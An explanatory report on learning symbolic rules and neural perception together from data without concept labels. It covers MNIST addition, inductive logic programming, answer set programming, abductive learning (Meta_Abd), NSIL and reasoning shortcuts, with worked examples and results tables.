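# Learning symbolic rules and neural perception together from data without concept labels

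## What is being learned, and why is it hard to learn both parts at once?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which is computation over discrete symbols by explicit rules. Neural networks handle raw inputs such as photographs and handwriting well, but people can rarely tell what a trained network computes by inspecting it. People can read, check and edit a rule-based program, but its input must already be symbolic. A common design therefore uses a network to turn the raw input into symbols and a program to compute the answer from them.

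In most systems of this kind, either an expert writes the rules or annotators label enough images to train the network beforehand. This report covers the harder case, where a system has to learn the network and the program together, usually from examples that pair raw inputs with final answers and contain nothing about the symbols in between.

### The two functions

Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, describe the problem with two functions. The perception function g maps one raw input to a latent concept, a symbol whose true value never appears in the training data. The reasoning function h maps the resulting symbols to the answer, which the training data do contain and which goes by the name of task label. For inputs x₁ to xₙ with task label y, the requirement is

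```
h( g(x₁), ..., g(xₙ) ) = y      for every training example
```

The standard small test is MNIST addition, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) used to test their system in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. MNIST is a public collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two of these images and the sum of their digits, such as a picture of a 1, a picture of a 2, and the number 3. Here the same g maps each image to a digit from 0 to 9, and h maps the two digits to a number from 0 to 18.

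Researchers often call such data unlabelled, meaning only that it lacks concept labels, which are annotations such as "this image shows a 2". It normally comes with a good deal of other information.

| Item | In MNIST addition | Available to the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | two images | yes |
| Task label | the sum | yes |
| Possible concept values | the list 0 to 9 | usually |
| Background knowledge | relations such as "A plus B equals C" | usually |
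| Concept labels | which digit each image shows | no |
| Reasoning function | "add the two digits" | no |

A background relation for "plus" makes the problem smaller, but the learner still has to choose that relation over others such as "times" and work out what to apply it to. Systems also differ in how much they assume. Cunnington and colleagues supply the full list of concept values and some limits on the form of the rules. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) supplies no arithmetic and only an upper limit on the number of symbols, but its reasoning function is a plain lookup table. Two accuracy figures on "MNIST addition" can therefore come from problems of quite different difficulty.

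### If-then rules and how a computer learns them

A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use this one, which defines the even numbers:

```
even(X)    :- zero(X).
even(X)    :- even(Y), succ2(Y,X).
succ2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. So X is even if X is zero, or if some even number Y is two below X. The last line defines "two below" as two steps of succ, the relation between a number and the next one. Names such as even and succ are called predicates. By applying the rules repeatedly, the computer derives that 0 is even, then 2, then 4. The definition of even is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, so three lines cover numbers of any size.

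Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds such a program from examples. The learner receives background knowledge (here the facts about zero and succ), positive examples such as even(4), and negative examples such as even(3). It looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The learner isn't given succ2 and has to invent it, a step called predicate invention. The designer also limits the form of the rules, for instance by listing which predicates may appear on which side of the `:-`, because there would otherwise be too many candidate programs to handle. Traditional ILP has a serious weakness for this problem because, as Evans and Grefenstette point out, one mislabelled example can be enough to keep it from finding the intended rule.

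Answer set programming, or ASP, is a richer language of the same family. It has exceptions, choices and constraints, and one program can have several solutions, called answer sets. Suppose a and b are the two images. Then the running example fits into three lines of ASP:

```
{ digit(I,D) : D = 0..9 } = 1 :- img(I).
sum(N) :- digit(a,N1), digit(b,N2), N = N1+N2.
:- not sum(3).
```

The first line is a choice rule that assigns each image exactly one digit. Next comes the addition rule. The last line has nothing before the `:-`, which makes it a constraint, and it rules out every solution where the sum is not 3. The constraint reduces the program's 100 solutions, called answer sets, from one for each pair of digits to four: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. Given a correct rule and a task label, an ASP solver can therefore list exactly the symbols that the perception function might have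 output for those images. That list is then used to train the network.

### When one half comes ready-made

In DeepProbLog, the system of Manhaeve and colleagues, the designer writes the addition rule by hand. The network outputs a probability for each of the ten digits, the system adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that yield the labelled sum, and training adjusts the network to raise that total. Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary convolutional network, the usual design for images, which took both pictures and chose directly among the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of the test sums right and the ordinary network 93.5%. With only 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's result then varied a great deal from run to run. The ordinary network did worse because it had to learn 100 combinations of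 digits, while DeepProbLog had to learn only ten digits. Without further training, the digit network also reached 93.4% on sums of two-digit numbers, close to the 95.2% of a network trained on those sums.

NeurASP does much the same with answer set programming (ASP) as the rule language. An experiment in *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) illustrates how much information correct rules contain about the symbols. A network trained on just 15 labelled pictures of Sudoku boards read 15% of the test boards without a mistake. Ruling out readings that break the Sudoku constraints raised this to 49%, and also requiring the puzzle to have a solution raised it to 71%, with no change to the network.

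The reverse arrangement fixes perception and learns the rules. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, start with a network already trained on labelled images. Its predictions become symbolic examples for an ILP system, each weighted by the network's confidence in that prediction. The rule learner minimises the length of the program plus the total weight of the examples it fails to explain, so ignoring a doubtful prediction adds little to this total. In one test, the system learned the rules of a card game from pictures of playing cards, some of which were swapped for cards from decks that were not in the network's training data. The learned rules were still more accurate than random forests and neural networks trained on the same predictions, even when those models had far more data.

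Evans and Grefenstette had earlier attached a rule learner to an MNIST network whose weights they froze after training. This learner found rules for "this digit is even" and "the left digit is less than the right one" from yes-or-no labels alone. For the less-than task, they withheld whole pairs of numbers from training, so the learner might never see a 2 beside a 4, for example. The rule learner's error stayed low with 70% of the pairs missing, while a plain network got worse as they withheld more pairs. They acknowledged that this was not yet joint learning, because they had trained the network in advance and fixed by hand how its outputs became symbols.

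Much current work still takes one half of the problem as given. *CTSketch* (2025) assumes a known program and makes it more efficient to train a network through it. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari and Finzel, 2026) keeps perception and rule learning as separate stages and still needs some concept labels, though as little as 1% of the usual number. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a challenge to learn rules from images without image labels while inventing predicates.

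When one part is supplied ready-made, its errors can carry over into the other. On CAVIAR, a benchmark of surveillance video, systems that learn rules about events usually start from a relation meaning "these two people are close", computed from coordinates using a hand-picked distance threshold. A bad threshold damages every rule that uses the relation, and the rule learner cannot correct it. *XLOG* (2026) replaces the threshold with a small network whose only training signal comes through the rules.

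### What the learner maximises

When neither half is ready-made, learning needs one measure of success that covers both. Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, wrote down an objective that later work has taken over, for example Charalambous, Aspis and Russo (2023), in *NeuralFastLAS*. Let θ stand for the network's weights, H for the learned program, B for the background knowledge and z for the hidden concept values. The aim is to choose H and θ so that the task labels in the training data become as probable as possible. Since nobody knows the true z, the probability of each label is a sum over every z there could be. Dai and Muggleton then treat the program as one more hidden quantity, and each term of the sum splits into three factors:

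```
P(y, H, z | B, x, θ)  =  P(y | B, H, z)  ×  P(H | B)  ×  P(z | x, θ)
```

P(y | B, H, z) is purely logical. It equals 1 if the program H and the background knowledge B imply the label y from the symbols z, and 0 otherwise. If the label is 3, a program that outputs 4 gets 0, the same as one that outputs 17.

P(H | B) is a prior over programs that is fixed before any data arrive and favours simple ones. Dai and Muggleton use 6/(πc)², where c is the program's complexity, for instance its length. Doubling c therefore divides the prior by four.

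The network computes P(z | x, θ). For two images, z is a pair of digits, and P(z | x, θ) is the probability that the first image shows the first digit times the probability that the second image shows the second digit.

An example from Manhaeve and colleagues illustrates the sum when the program is already known to be addition, so only the network's factor can change. The images show a 0 and a 1, and the label is 1. At this point in training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Two readings give the label 1. The reading "0, then 1" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "1, then 0" has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a total of 0.50. Because "0, then 1" contributes 96% of this total, a training step on the example raises the first image's probability of being a 0 and lowers its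 probability of being a 1.

So the network gets better at recognising individual digits although no label identified one. But the update helped only because the network's probabilities already favoured the correct reading. If they had favoured "1, then 0", the same label would have strengthened the mistake, and other examples would have had to undo it.

### How many explanations a label leaves open

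Those other examples help more when each allows fewer readings. With addition known, a sum of 0 can only be two zeros, and a sum of 18 can only be two nines. A sum of 3 allows four ordered pairs of digits, and a sum of 9 allows ten. If all pairs are equally common, the average training example allows 6.7, which is few enough to learn from. The extreme sums show what zeros and nines look like. If one image in a pair with sum 3 is then recognised as a 0, the other must be a 3, and the remaining digits can be identified in the same way, working inwards from the extremes.

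Longer inputs have far more possible readings, such as 6,000 for five images with the sum 22. The possibilities also multiply across examples, so three pairs of images that each sum to 9 have 10 × 10 × 10 joint readings. Dai and Muggleton gave DeepProbLog the correct program for sums of two to five images, and training still had not finished after 72 hours. *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* (2024) rejects the option of training a separate network for every mapping from images to symbols that fits the labels and keeping the best, because the number of such mappings grows exponentially.

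All these counts assume that the rule is known. If it is unknown, a label of 3 no longer narrows the pair down to four possibilities, since the function might map any of the 100 pairs to 3. Daniele and colleagues store the reasoning function as a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each of the 100 cells can hold any of the 19 sums, which gives 19¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 7.5 × 10¹²⁷. No method tries them one at a time. Designers supply background knowledge and a preference for short programs mainly because these greatly reduce the number of serious candidates, but neither determines which program to try while the network's predictions are still unreliable.

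### Why each part needs the other to be right first

According to Charalambous and colleagues, learning both parts at once is hard because the rule learner receives very noisy symbols while the network is untrained, and the network has no reliable training signal until the rule learner has found the correct rules.

An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so all 100 digit pairs are equally likely and the rule learner has no information about which digits the images show. If the current rule happens to be correct, training on a label of 3 moves the first image equally towards 0, 1, 2 and 3, which correctly narrows the options but doesn't identify the digit. If the current rule is instead "take the larger digit", seven pairs explain the label 3, and in four of them the first digit is a 3. Training therefore pushes pictures of 0, 1 and 2 towards the symbol 3, and the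 next round of rule learning starts from symbols that have been fitted to the wrong rule.

Labels above 9 would expose that mistake, because the larger of two digits is never more than 9. Other mistakes remain consistent with the labels. Dai and Muggleton give the example of three images, 1, 2 and 3, with the label 6. If the network reads them correctly, the rule could be the sum or the product, since both equal 6. If it misreads the 1 as a 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also fits. They conclude that the program and the concept values are "entangled" and that one cannot treat them independently.

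The obvious remedy is to alternate between the two parts, holding one fixed while improving the other. This can work, but it can also lock in an early error. If a poor initial network determines which symbols look best, and those symbols then become its training targets, the network fits its own bad guesses. *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* identifies this overfitting as a weakness of the approach even when the symbolic constraints are known and correct.

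A second obstacle is the method of learning. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result, then improves the result through many small steps. This works well with a fixed program because the probability of the label changes smoothly with the network's outputs, as in the calculation with 0.48 and 0.02. But a program cannot change gradually from "plus" to "times", and the logical factor in the objective can only be 0 or 1. As Cunnington and colleagues note, standard gradient methods therefore cannot learn h.

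One approach is to search through programs and train only the network by gradient descent. To do this, Meta_Abd (Dai and Muggleton) reasons backwards from the label to the symbols that would explain it, while NSIL (Cunnington and colleagues) uses the partly trained network's performance to guide the search for rules. The other approach is to replace the program during training with a numerical substitute that has gradients.

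### Symbols without meaning and programs that only copy

A learner may satisfy every label without having learned digits. The underlying question predates the field. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a formal system's symbols could have meaning within the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret it. A program manipulates its symbols by their shape alone. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines words only in Chinese.

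In neuro-symbolic systems, the network is supposed to link symbols to the world. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that people tend to take this link for granted. A designer names a symbol red_light and expects it to be active when there is a red light, but training on task labels enforces only correct answers. The same problem can arise in MNIST addition if the reasoning function is a table whose entries can take any value. If the network outputs 9 − n for every picture of the digit n, and the cell for symbols i and j contains 18 − i − j, every sum is still correct. Evans and Grefenstette saw this happen when they let their system learn part of the mapping from images to symbols. The task was to learn the relation between a number and the one before it, but the system mapped pictures of n to 9 − n and used the successor relation,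 which runs the other way.

A consistent renaming like this does little harm, since one can translate it back. Other errors destroy information, and they can occur even when the rules are fixed and correct. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, and others call this failure a reasoning shortcut. For example, Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog three images, the last showing the sum of the first two, with no number as a label. The network soon learned to output 0 for every image, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. To get real digits, they had to add a large enough penalty for using too few of the network's symbols. The network still collapsed at a penalty weight of 2, sometimes found the digits at 4, and found them consistently at 8.

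When the program is learned too, a more complete failure is possible, in which the network learns the whole mapping from input to output and the program becomes the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Tang and Ellis raise this problem in *From Perception to Programs*. For addition, the network could take both images at once and output one of 19 symbols, which the program would then copy. Nothing in the objective penalises this solution. Every label is correct, so the logical factor is satisfied, and the copying program is about as short as a program can be, so the prior favours it over addition.

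It would be the ordinary convolutional network from the DeepProbLog comparison with a symbolic label attached to the end. That network got 93.5% of the sums right but contained no digit classifier that could be reused for longer numbers. Tang and Ellis measured the same effect on a set of small arithmetic formulas with images in place of the digits. On ordinary test data, a network with no program matched their full system, with a loss of 0.11 for both. When they trained on digits below 5 and tested on digits from 5 upwards, the network's loss rose to 1.03, while the full system's was 0.07.

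MNIST addition in its usual form rules out the copying solution. The network processes one image at a time and has ten outputs, so its output for either image can't contain the sum, and some of the work is left for the program. This protection comes from the designer's choice of architecture and is weaker for simpler tasks. When Evans and Grefenstette asked their system to decide whether a single image showed a zero, the trained part of the system reliably mapped pictures of zero to the symbol 0. It spread its probability for every other digit over many symbols, because the task didn't require telling those digits apart.

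## How can logical abduction supply the missing labels?

A learner without concept labels can produce provisional ones if it has some rules to reason with. It uses abduction, which means inferring facts that would explain an observation. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, illustrate this with wet shoes. Wet grass would explain them, and either rain or a sprinkler would explain the wet grass. If it didn't rain last night, the sprinkler is the only remaining explanation. In abductive learning, the learner observes the task label and infers a set of concept values that would explain it.

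*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The network predicts a symbol for each image. If the rules don't derive the task label from those symbols, a reasoner lists every combination of symbols that would yield it. The system picks the combination that is most probable under the current network, the network trains on those symbols as labels, and the loop repeats. The weak point is the choice of combination, because a wrong pick becomes a wrong training label. If two two-digit numbers sum to 86, for example, the list has 87 entries, and only one matches the images.

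Dai and colleagues took the idea from Charles Bowditch's decipherment of Mayan numerals. Bowditch guessed which number each carved head stood for, calculated the dates those guesses implied, and revised the guesses that contradicted the dates on the tablet. Dai and colleagues' task was to judge whether handwritten binary equations are correct, with no labels for the images of 0, 1, + and =. An untrained network might read a correct equation as 11111, which isn't an equation. The system blanks out up to two symbols and the reasoner fills them in, which can give 1+1=1 together with a new rule that 1 plus 1 makes 1. The rule is wrong for binary addition and at least one digit is mislabeled, but the labels for + and = are now right and the network can learn from them.

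This system learned from equations of five to eight symbols and stayed above 80% accuracy on equations of up to 26 symbols. Two neural networks trained on the full range of lengths fell towards chance as the equations got longer. But the system learned only a small part of the reasoning function, a table of what each pair of digits gives. The designers had already written the procedure that works through two numbers digit by digit.

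### Treating the program as one more unknown

Meta_Abd, the system of Dai and Muggleton, learns the program as well. It follows the pattern of expectation maximisation, a standard method for models with unobserved quantities, which alternates between estimating those quantities and adjusting the model. The unobserved quantities here are the program H and the concept values z. One round goes as follows:

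1. Propose a program H built from the background knowledge.
2. For each training example, use H and the task label to abduce the values of z from which H would derive that label.
3. Score each pair of H and z by the prior on the program times the network's probability for z.
4. Keep the pair with the highest score, train the network on its z, and start again with the improved network.

For a batch of n examples, the score is

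```
score(H, z)  =  P(H | B)  ×  P(z₁ | x₁, θ)  ×  ...  ×  P(zₙ | xₙ, θ)
```

The logical factor from the full objective drops out because step 2 produces only values for which it equals 1. The prior appears once because the whole batch shares one program, while the network contributes one factor per example. The preference for short programs therefore matters less as the batch grows.

Standard expectation maximisation would average over all pairs of H and z, weighted by their probability. Meta_Abd keeps only the best pair, which takes much less computation, but the network then trains on that pair's z as if it were certain, even if the second-best pair was almost as good.

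### Three images with a total of 6

An example adapted from Dai and Muggleton has three images, a clear 2, a clear 3 and a badly written 1, with the task label 6. There are 1,000 possible readings. Suppose the system proposes this program:

```
total(List,Sum) :- add(List,Rest), total(Rest,Sum).
total(List,Sum) :- eq(List,Sum).
```

The relation add replaces the first two items of a list with their sum. The first rule applies it and then calls total again on the shorter list, and the second rule ends the process by setting the result equal to the answer. Since nobody knows the digits yet, add can't calculate anything, so it records an equation instead. For images a, b and c, the program leaves behind

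```
a + b = N1,    N1 + c = N2,    N2 = 6
```

A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of equations, reduces the 1,000 readings to 28. None of the 28 contains a digit above 6.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the first image being a 2 and 0.90 to the second being a 3, with the rest spread evenly over the other digits. For the third image, it assigns 0.50 to 7, 0.30 to 1 and 0.025 to each other digit. Without the label, the most probable reading would be 2, 3, 7. The constraints exclude the 7, and if the first two images are 2 and 3, the third can only be 1. The reading 2, 3, 1 has probability 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.243, about a thousand times that of the next allowed reading. The network therefore trains on the third image as a 1, although it gave 7 a higher probability.

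The system also has to compare programs. The table uses the same network probabilities and the prior 6/(πc)², where the complexity c is the number of rules.

| Program | Rules | Readings that give 6 | Best reading | Probability of that reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all three | 2 | 28 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.243 | 0.037 |
| Multiply all three | 2 | 9 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.243 | 0.037 |
| Multiply the last two | 2 | 40 | 2, 3, 2 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
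| Add the first two | 1 | 70 | 2, 4, 7 or 3, 3, 7 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The shortest program scores lower because it needs an improbable reading of the images. Addition and multiplication tie, so a second example is needed to choose between them. In this example, the images show 7, 3 and 5, the label is 15, and the network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.90. Addition fits the correct reading, which has a probability of 0.729. Multiplication fits only if the 7 is misread as a 1, and its best reading has a probability of 0.009. Over the two examples together, addition scores 81 times as high as multiplication.

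An untrained network can't help choose a program, but the labels can rule out candidates. No product of digits equals 11 or 13, so one example with either total rules out the program that only multiplies. A total of 20 rules out adding just the first two digits, whose sum is at most 18. In tasks like these, the labels can point to the right program before the network has learned to recognize digits, so the circular dependence between network and program is weaker than it first appears. It would be stronger with yes-or-no labels, which exclude far fewer programs.

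### Meta-rules and the order of the search

Meta_Abd builds its programs from meta-rules, which are templates for rules with the names of the relations left open. A common one is the chain:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

The search has to find relations to put in place of P, Q and R. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) works through an example with Metagol, an earlier system that searches in the same way but needs symbolic input. The task is to get from the list [i, l, p] to the letter p, using head, which returns the first item of a list, and tail, which removes it. Metagol uses the chain twice. With descriptive names for the relations, its program is:

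```
third(List,Item) :- drop2(List,Rest), head(Rest,Item).
drop2(List,Rest) :- tail(List,Mid), tail(Mid,Rest).
```

Metagol invented the predicate drop2, which removes two items, because no single supplied relation could fill that place in the template.

Meta_Abd searches by trying to prove the training examples. To prove a statement, it can derive it from the background knowledge, match it to a meta-rule and add the resulting rule to the program, or abduce an equation about the images that would make it true. Dai and Muggleton added the last option to the existing technique. The finished program is the set of rules used in a successful proof. Meta_Abd abandons a partial proof as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete proof so far.

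The program for sums needs only two templates, or meta-rules, one for recursion and one that lets a rule call a single relation. In a worst-case test by Dai and Muggleton, inference on a batch of sums took 0.64 seconds with two meta-rules, 1.52 with three and 1.57 with nine, so using a more general set seemed to add little inference time.

*Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) reports much worse results for a related system that also generates images. On products of digits, the rule search succeeded 95% of the time with hand-picked meta-rules and 17% of the time with two random ones. With all six in the pool, every search exceeded the 30-second limit. The difference from Dai and Muggleton's results is probably due to the choice of meta-rules. One of the six swaps the two arguments of a relation, which sends the search into a loop when combined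 with recursion, and Dai and Muggleton's set has no such meta-rule. A small network trained to choose meta-rules raised the success rate to 81%, but a person still had to write the meta-rules it chose from.

Meta_Abd proposes the program first and then works out the concept values. The opposite order would be to guess the digits in every image and then use an inductive logic programming (ILP) system to search for a program that fits them. Ten sequences of three images allow 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint guesses, and almost none of them fit any short program. The ILP system also can't reject a guess until it has searched for a program and failed to find one.

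Once the program is fixed, the examples no longer depend on one another. The solver can handle each sequence separately, even in parallel, so the total work for ten sequences is the sum of the work for each rather than the product. There are also far fewer short programs than joint readings. Dai and Muggleton compared both orders on a batch of sums and found that choosing the program first took far fewer steps of logical inference.

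### Sums and products of handwritten digits

The main experiments used sequences of MNIST digits labelled only with their sum or their product. Dai and Muggleton trained on 3,000 sequences of two to five images and tested on 10,000 sequences of each test length, up to 100 images for sums and 15 for products. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results.

In both tasks, the designer supplied the list of ten digits, a network that processes one image at a time, the relations add, mult and eq, some basic list operations, the meta-rules, and a solver that can already do arithmetic. The system had to learn a digit classifier from scratch and find a program of two rules. Finding the program mostly comes down to choosing add or mult and applying it until one number is left. The program works for sequences of any length, but the search for it is small.

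The comparison systems were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One was a plain LSTM, a common type. Two others added neural accumulators (NAC) or neural arithmetic logic units (NALU), which are layers designed to make arithmetic easier to learn. For sums, the table gives the average distance between the system's answer and the true total.

| System | Digit accuracy | Error, 5 images | Error, 10 images | Error, 100 images |
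|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with NAC | 7.0% | 6.1 | 29.9 | 435.4 |
| LSTM with NALU | 0.0% | 6.2 | 32.8 | 438.3 |
| Meta_Abd | 95.3% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |

A hundred random digits add up to 450 on average, so a system that always answered 0 would do about as well as the three networks on the longest sequences. Training on 10,000 sequences reduced the LSTM with NAC's error on five images to 1.9, but its error on 100 images was still 424. It had learned to fit totals of the size it saw in training rather than to add. Meta_Abd's program adds exactly, so its remaining error comes from misread digits. At 95.3% accuracy, it misreads about five images in every hundred, and some of those mistakes cancel out in the sum.

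On products, Meta_Abd reached a digit accuracy of 97.7%. Its error on sequences of 15 images was 2.4 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 18 to 22 for the recurrent networks. (These sequences contained no zeros, since otherwise most of the answers would have been 0.)

The comparison favours Meta_Abd in two ways. First, digit accuracy was measured on sequences of one image, which are shorter than any training sequence. This doesn't hurt Meta_Abd, because its network always handles single images, but the recurrent networks had never needed to output a single digit. Second, Dai and Muggleton describe NAC, NALU and Meta_Abd as having the same amount of background knowledge, but a relation that adds exactly helps much more than a layer that can learn to approximate addition. The results are therefore good evidence for using exact arithmetic and recursion where they are available, but weaker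 evidence about learning programs in general.

DeepProbLog is a fairer comparison in this respect because Dai and Muggleton gave it the correct program and left it only the digits to learn. Its training on sums did not finish within the 72-hour limit. Its training on products did finish, with a digit accuracy of 93.6%, but the tests on longer sequences exceeded the same limit. DeepProbLog has to cover all the readings that explain a label, whereas Meta_Abd needs only the best one. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with DeepProbLog in 2025, when they used small photographs in place of handwritten digits. It needed more than 12 hours to add two-digit numbers, while ordinary abductive learning took 27 minutes.

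Dai and Muggleton also trained Meta_Abd to sort images of digits, where it reused a program and a network from an earlier, simpler task.

### When the loop settles on the wrong labels

Keeping only the best reading can leave training stuck in a local optimum, as Dai and Muggleton sometimes found. No small change improves such a state, although a better one exists elsewhere. The abduced labels agree with the network's wrong digit predictions, so each round of training reinforces the mistake.

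It happened more often with sums than with products, because a sum leaves more readings possible. For three digits, 73 readings add up to 15, but only six multiply to 15. The most common sums allow 75 readings, while no nonzero product allows more than 24. A product of zero is nearly useless as a label, because 271 of the 1,000 possible readings give it. Errors also cancel out more easily in a sum. If the network reads a 3 as a 4 and a 5 as a 4, the sum stays the same, but the product changes from 15 to 16.

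Dai and Muggleton got better results on sums by first training the network on one labelled image of each digit, ten labels in all. This pretraining gave it an accuracy of only 20 to 35%, but after the usual training on sums, digit accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 95.3% without pretraining, and the error on 100 images fell from 6.6 to 4.7. On products, where the loop rarely got stuck, accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 97.9%. With the same pretraining, the LSTM with NAC reached only 49.8% digit accuracy and had an error of 426 on 100 images. Because the 98.1% result used ten digit labels, it does not count as learning without concept labels.

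*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) examined how such errors become permanent. Using fixed, correct rules, the model had to tell cats from birds in 24 photographs, divided into six groups of four, with only the number of cats in each group as a label. There are 9,216 ways to label the photographs that match those counts. In 96 training runs, the model matched every count with high confidence, but in 93 of them it mislabelled at least one photograph. Runs that began with identical weights and differed only in how they turned errors into weight changes labelled a median of 10 photographs differently. The model averaged over all allowed labellings instead of picking the best, so Meta_Abd's shortcut can't be the only cause of the problem.

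They also proved that, with sufficiently small training steps, a model can't change any label, right or wrong, once its probabilities for all allowed readings add up to more than one half. This holds if any two allowed readings differ in at least two labels, as they do when the number of cats is fixed. For the model to change its label for one photograph, that photograph's probability of being a cat has to pass through one half. At that point, whatever the other labels are, at most one of the two options for this photograph is allowed, so the total can't be above one half. Sufficiently small steps never lower the total, so once it is above one half, no photograph's probability can reach one half. Gao and Jiang tried 288 times to make a model change its labels after this point by altering how it updated its weights, and no label changed.

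The pattern held for whole networks trained on 1,024 photographs, although errors were more to be expected with only 24 photographs and so many allowed labellings. Two standard training algorithms, SGD and Adam, started from the same network and ended with different labels for a median of 90 photographs, even though both matched every count. Each extra percentage point of mislabelled training photographs lowered accuracy on new images by about one point.

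Another remedy is to allow fewer possible readings at the start. Hu and colleagues introduce the rules in stages, so that the network first learns a few concepts and then uses them to narrow down the rest. For sums of four-digit numbers, this raised test accuracy from 73.1% to 76.3% and cut training time from 254 minutes to 133. On a task where the only label was whether any two chess pieces attack each other, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 86.8%. However, their method selects the training examples for each stage by the concepts that appear in them, which a learner with no concept labels would not know.

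## How can a half-trained network guide the search for rules?

In every round, Meta_Abd chooses one program and one reading of the images. The Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner (NSIL) of Cunnington and colleagues chooses only a program and trains the network on every reading that program allows. It then uses the result as evidence about the program. If the system still gets most examples of some label wrong after training, the program's rules for that label are probably wrong, and the next search should favor different ones.

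### Programs that pay for the examples they miss

NSIL needs a rule learner that can work with doubtful evidence. It uses ILASP or FastLAS, two systems that learn answer set programs. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate the approach with three coins. One throw gives heads, tails, heads, and another gives heads, heads, tails. From these two examples, ILASP learns:

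```
heads(C) :- coin(C), not tails(C).
tails(C) :- coin(C), not heads(C).
```

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement after it. The program has eight answer sets, one for each way the three coins can land, and it covers an example if at least one answer set agrees with the example. A single throw wouldn't be enough to learn these rules, because a plain list of its three results would be shorter than the rules.

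As in FFNSL, an example can carry a penalty for leaving it uncovered, and the learner looks for the program H with the lowest score:

```
score(H)  =  number of literals in H  +  penalties of the examples H leaves uncovered
```

A literal is one condition or conclusion in a rule, so each of the coin rules has three. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) gives a minimal case with two contradictory examples. The program must cover one, and leaving the other uncovered adds a penalty of 1. FastLAS returns a program with a single literal and a score of 2, one point for the literal and one for the uncovered example.

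The penalties therefore largely determine which program the search selects. FFNSL could take them from a trained network, but NSIL starts with an untrained one and has to set them again after each pass through the data.

### One round of NSIL

The loop has four steps:

1. The rule learner finds an initial program that can reach every task label, meaning that at least one combination of concept values produces each label.
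2. The network trains for one epoch (one pass through the data) on all the concept values that the program allows.
3. NSIL compares the system's answers with the task labels and sets the penalties on a collection of corrective examples.
4. The rule learner finds the program with the lowest score under the new penalties, and the loop returns to step 2.

Step 1 uses only the lists of concepts and labels, not the images, but it can still identify the correct program if the labels rule out all the others. When several programs can produce every label, the choice between them is close to a guess, and the later steps have to correct it.

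For step 2, NSIL uses Yang and colleagues' system, NeurASP, but gives it its own current program instead of one written by an expert. Training raises the total probability of all answer sets that give the label.

A corrective example represents the claim that a certain combination of concept values should, or should not, lead to a certain label. Its penalty comes from one of two measurements. The first is the label's false negative rate, the percentage of training examples with that label that the system labels incorrectly. When this rate is high, NSIL raises the penalty for keeping the program's current explanations of the label. The second is the network's confidence. If the network is fairly confident about which digits a pair of images shows, NSIL gives more weight to the claim that those digits should produce the pair's label. Charalambous and colleagues describe this as a mix of exploration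 and exploitation, since failures push the search toward other explanations while confident predictions let it build on what the network has learned.

### Correcting a wrong program

This example, adapted from Cunnington and colleagues, shows one update. In the Even9Plus task, each input is a pair of digit images and each label is a number from 0 to 18. In the version Charalambous and colleagues describe, the label is the second digit, plus nine if the first digit is even. Suppose the system starts with addition as its rule, which can also produce every label from 0 to 18.

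Under addition, the label 2 has three answer sets: 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0. The network trains on those digits although the images mostly show others, and after an epoch the system gets 95% of the examples with this label wrong. NSIL turns this false negative rate into a penalty of 95 on each of three corrective examples. Each example marks one of these pairs as not giving 2, which is correct for Even9Plus.

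Suppose the network also reads one pair with the label 2 as a 3 and a 2, with a confidence of 75%. This adds a corrective example with a penalty of 75, which states that 3 and 2 should give 2. Addition violates all four examples. Keeping it now costs 3 × 95 + 75 = 360 points on top of its own two literals. The correct program has six literals and violates none of them:

```
result(A,B,N) :- even(A), plus_nine(B,N).
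result(A,B,N) :- not even(A), eq(B,N).
```

Four statements about one label would not single out this program, but NSIL sets penalties for the other 18 labels in the same way.

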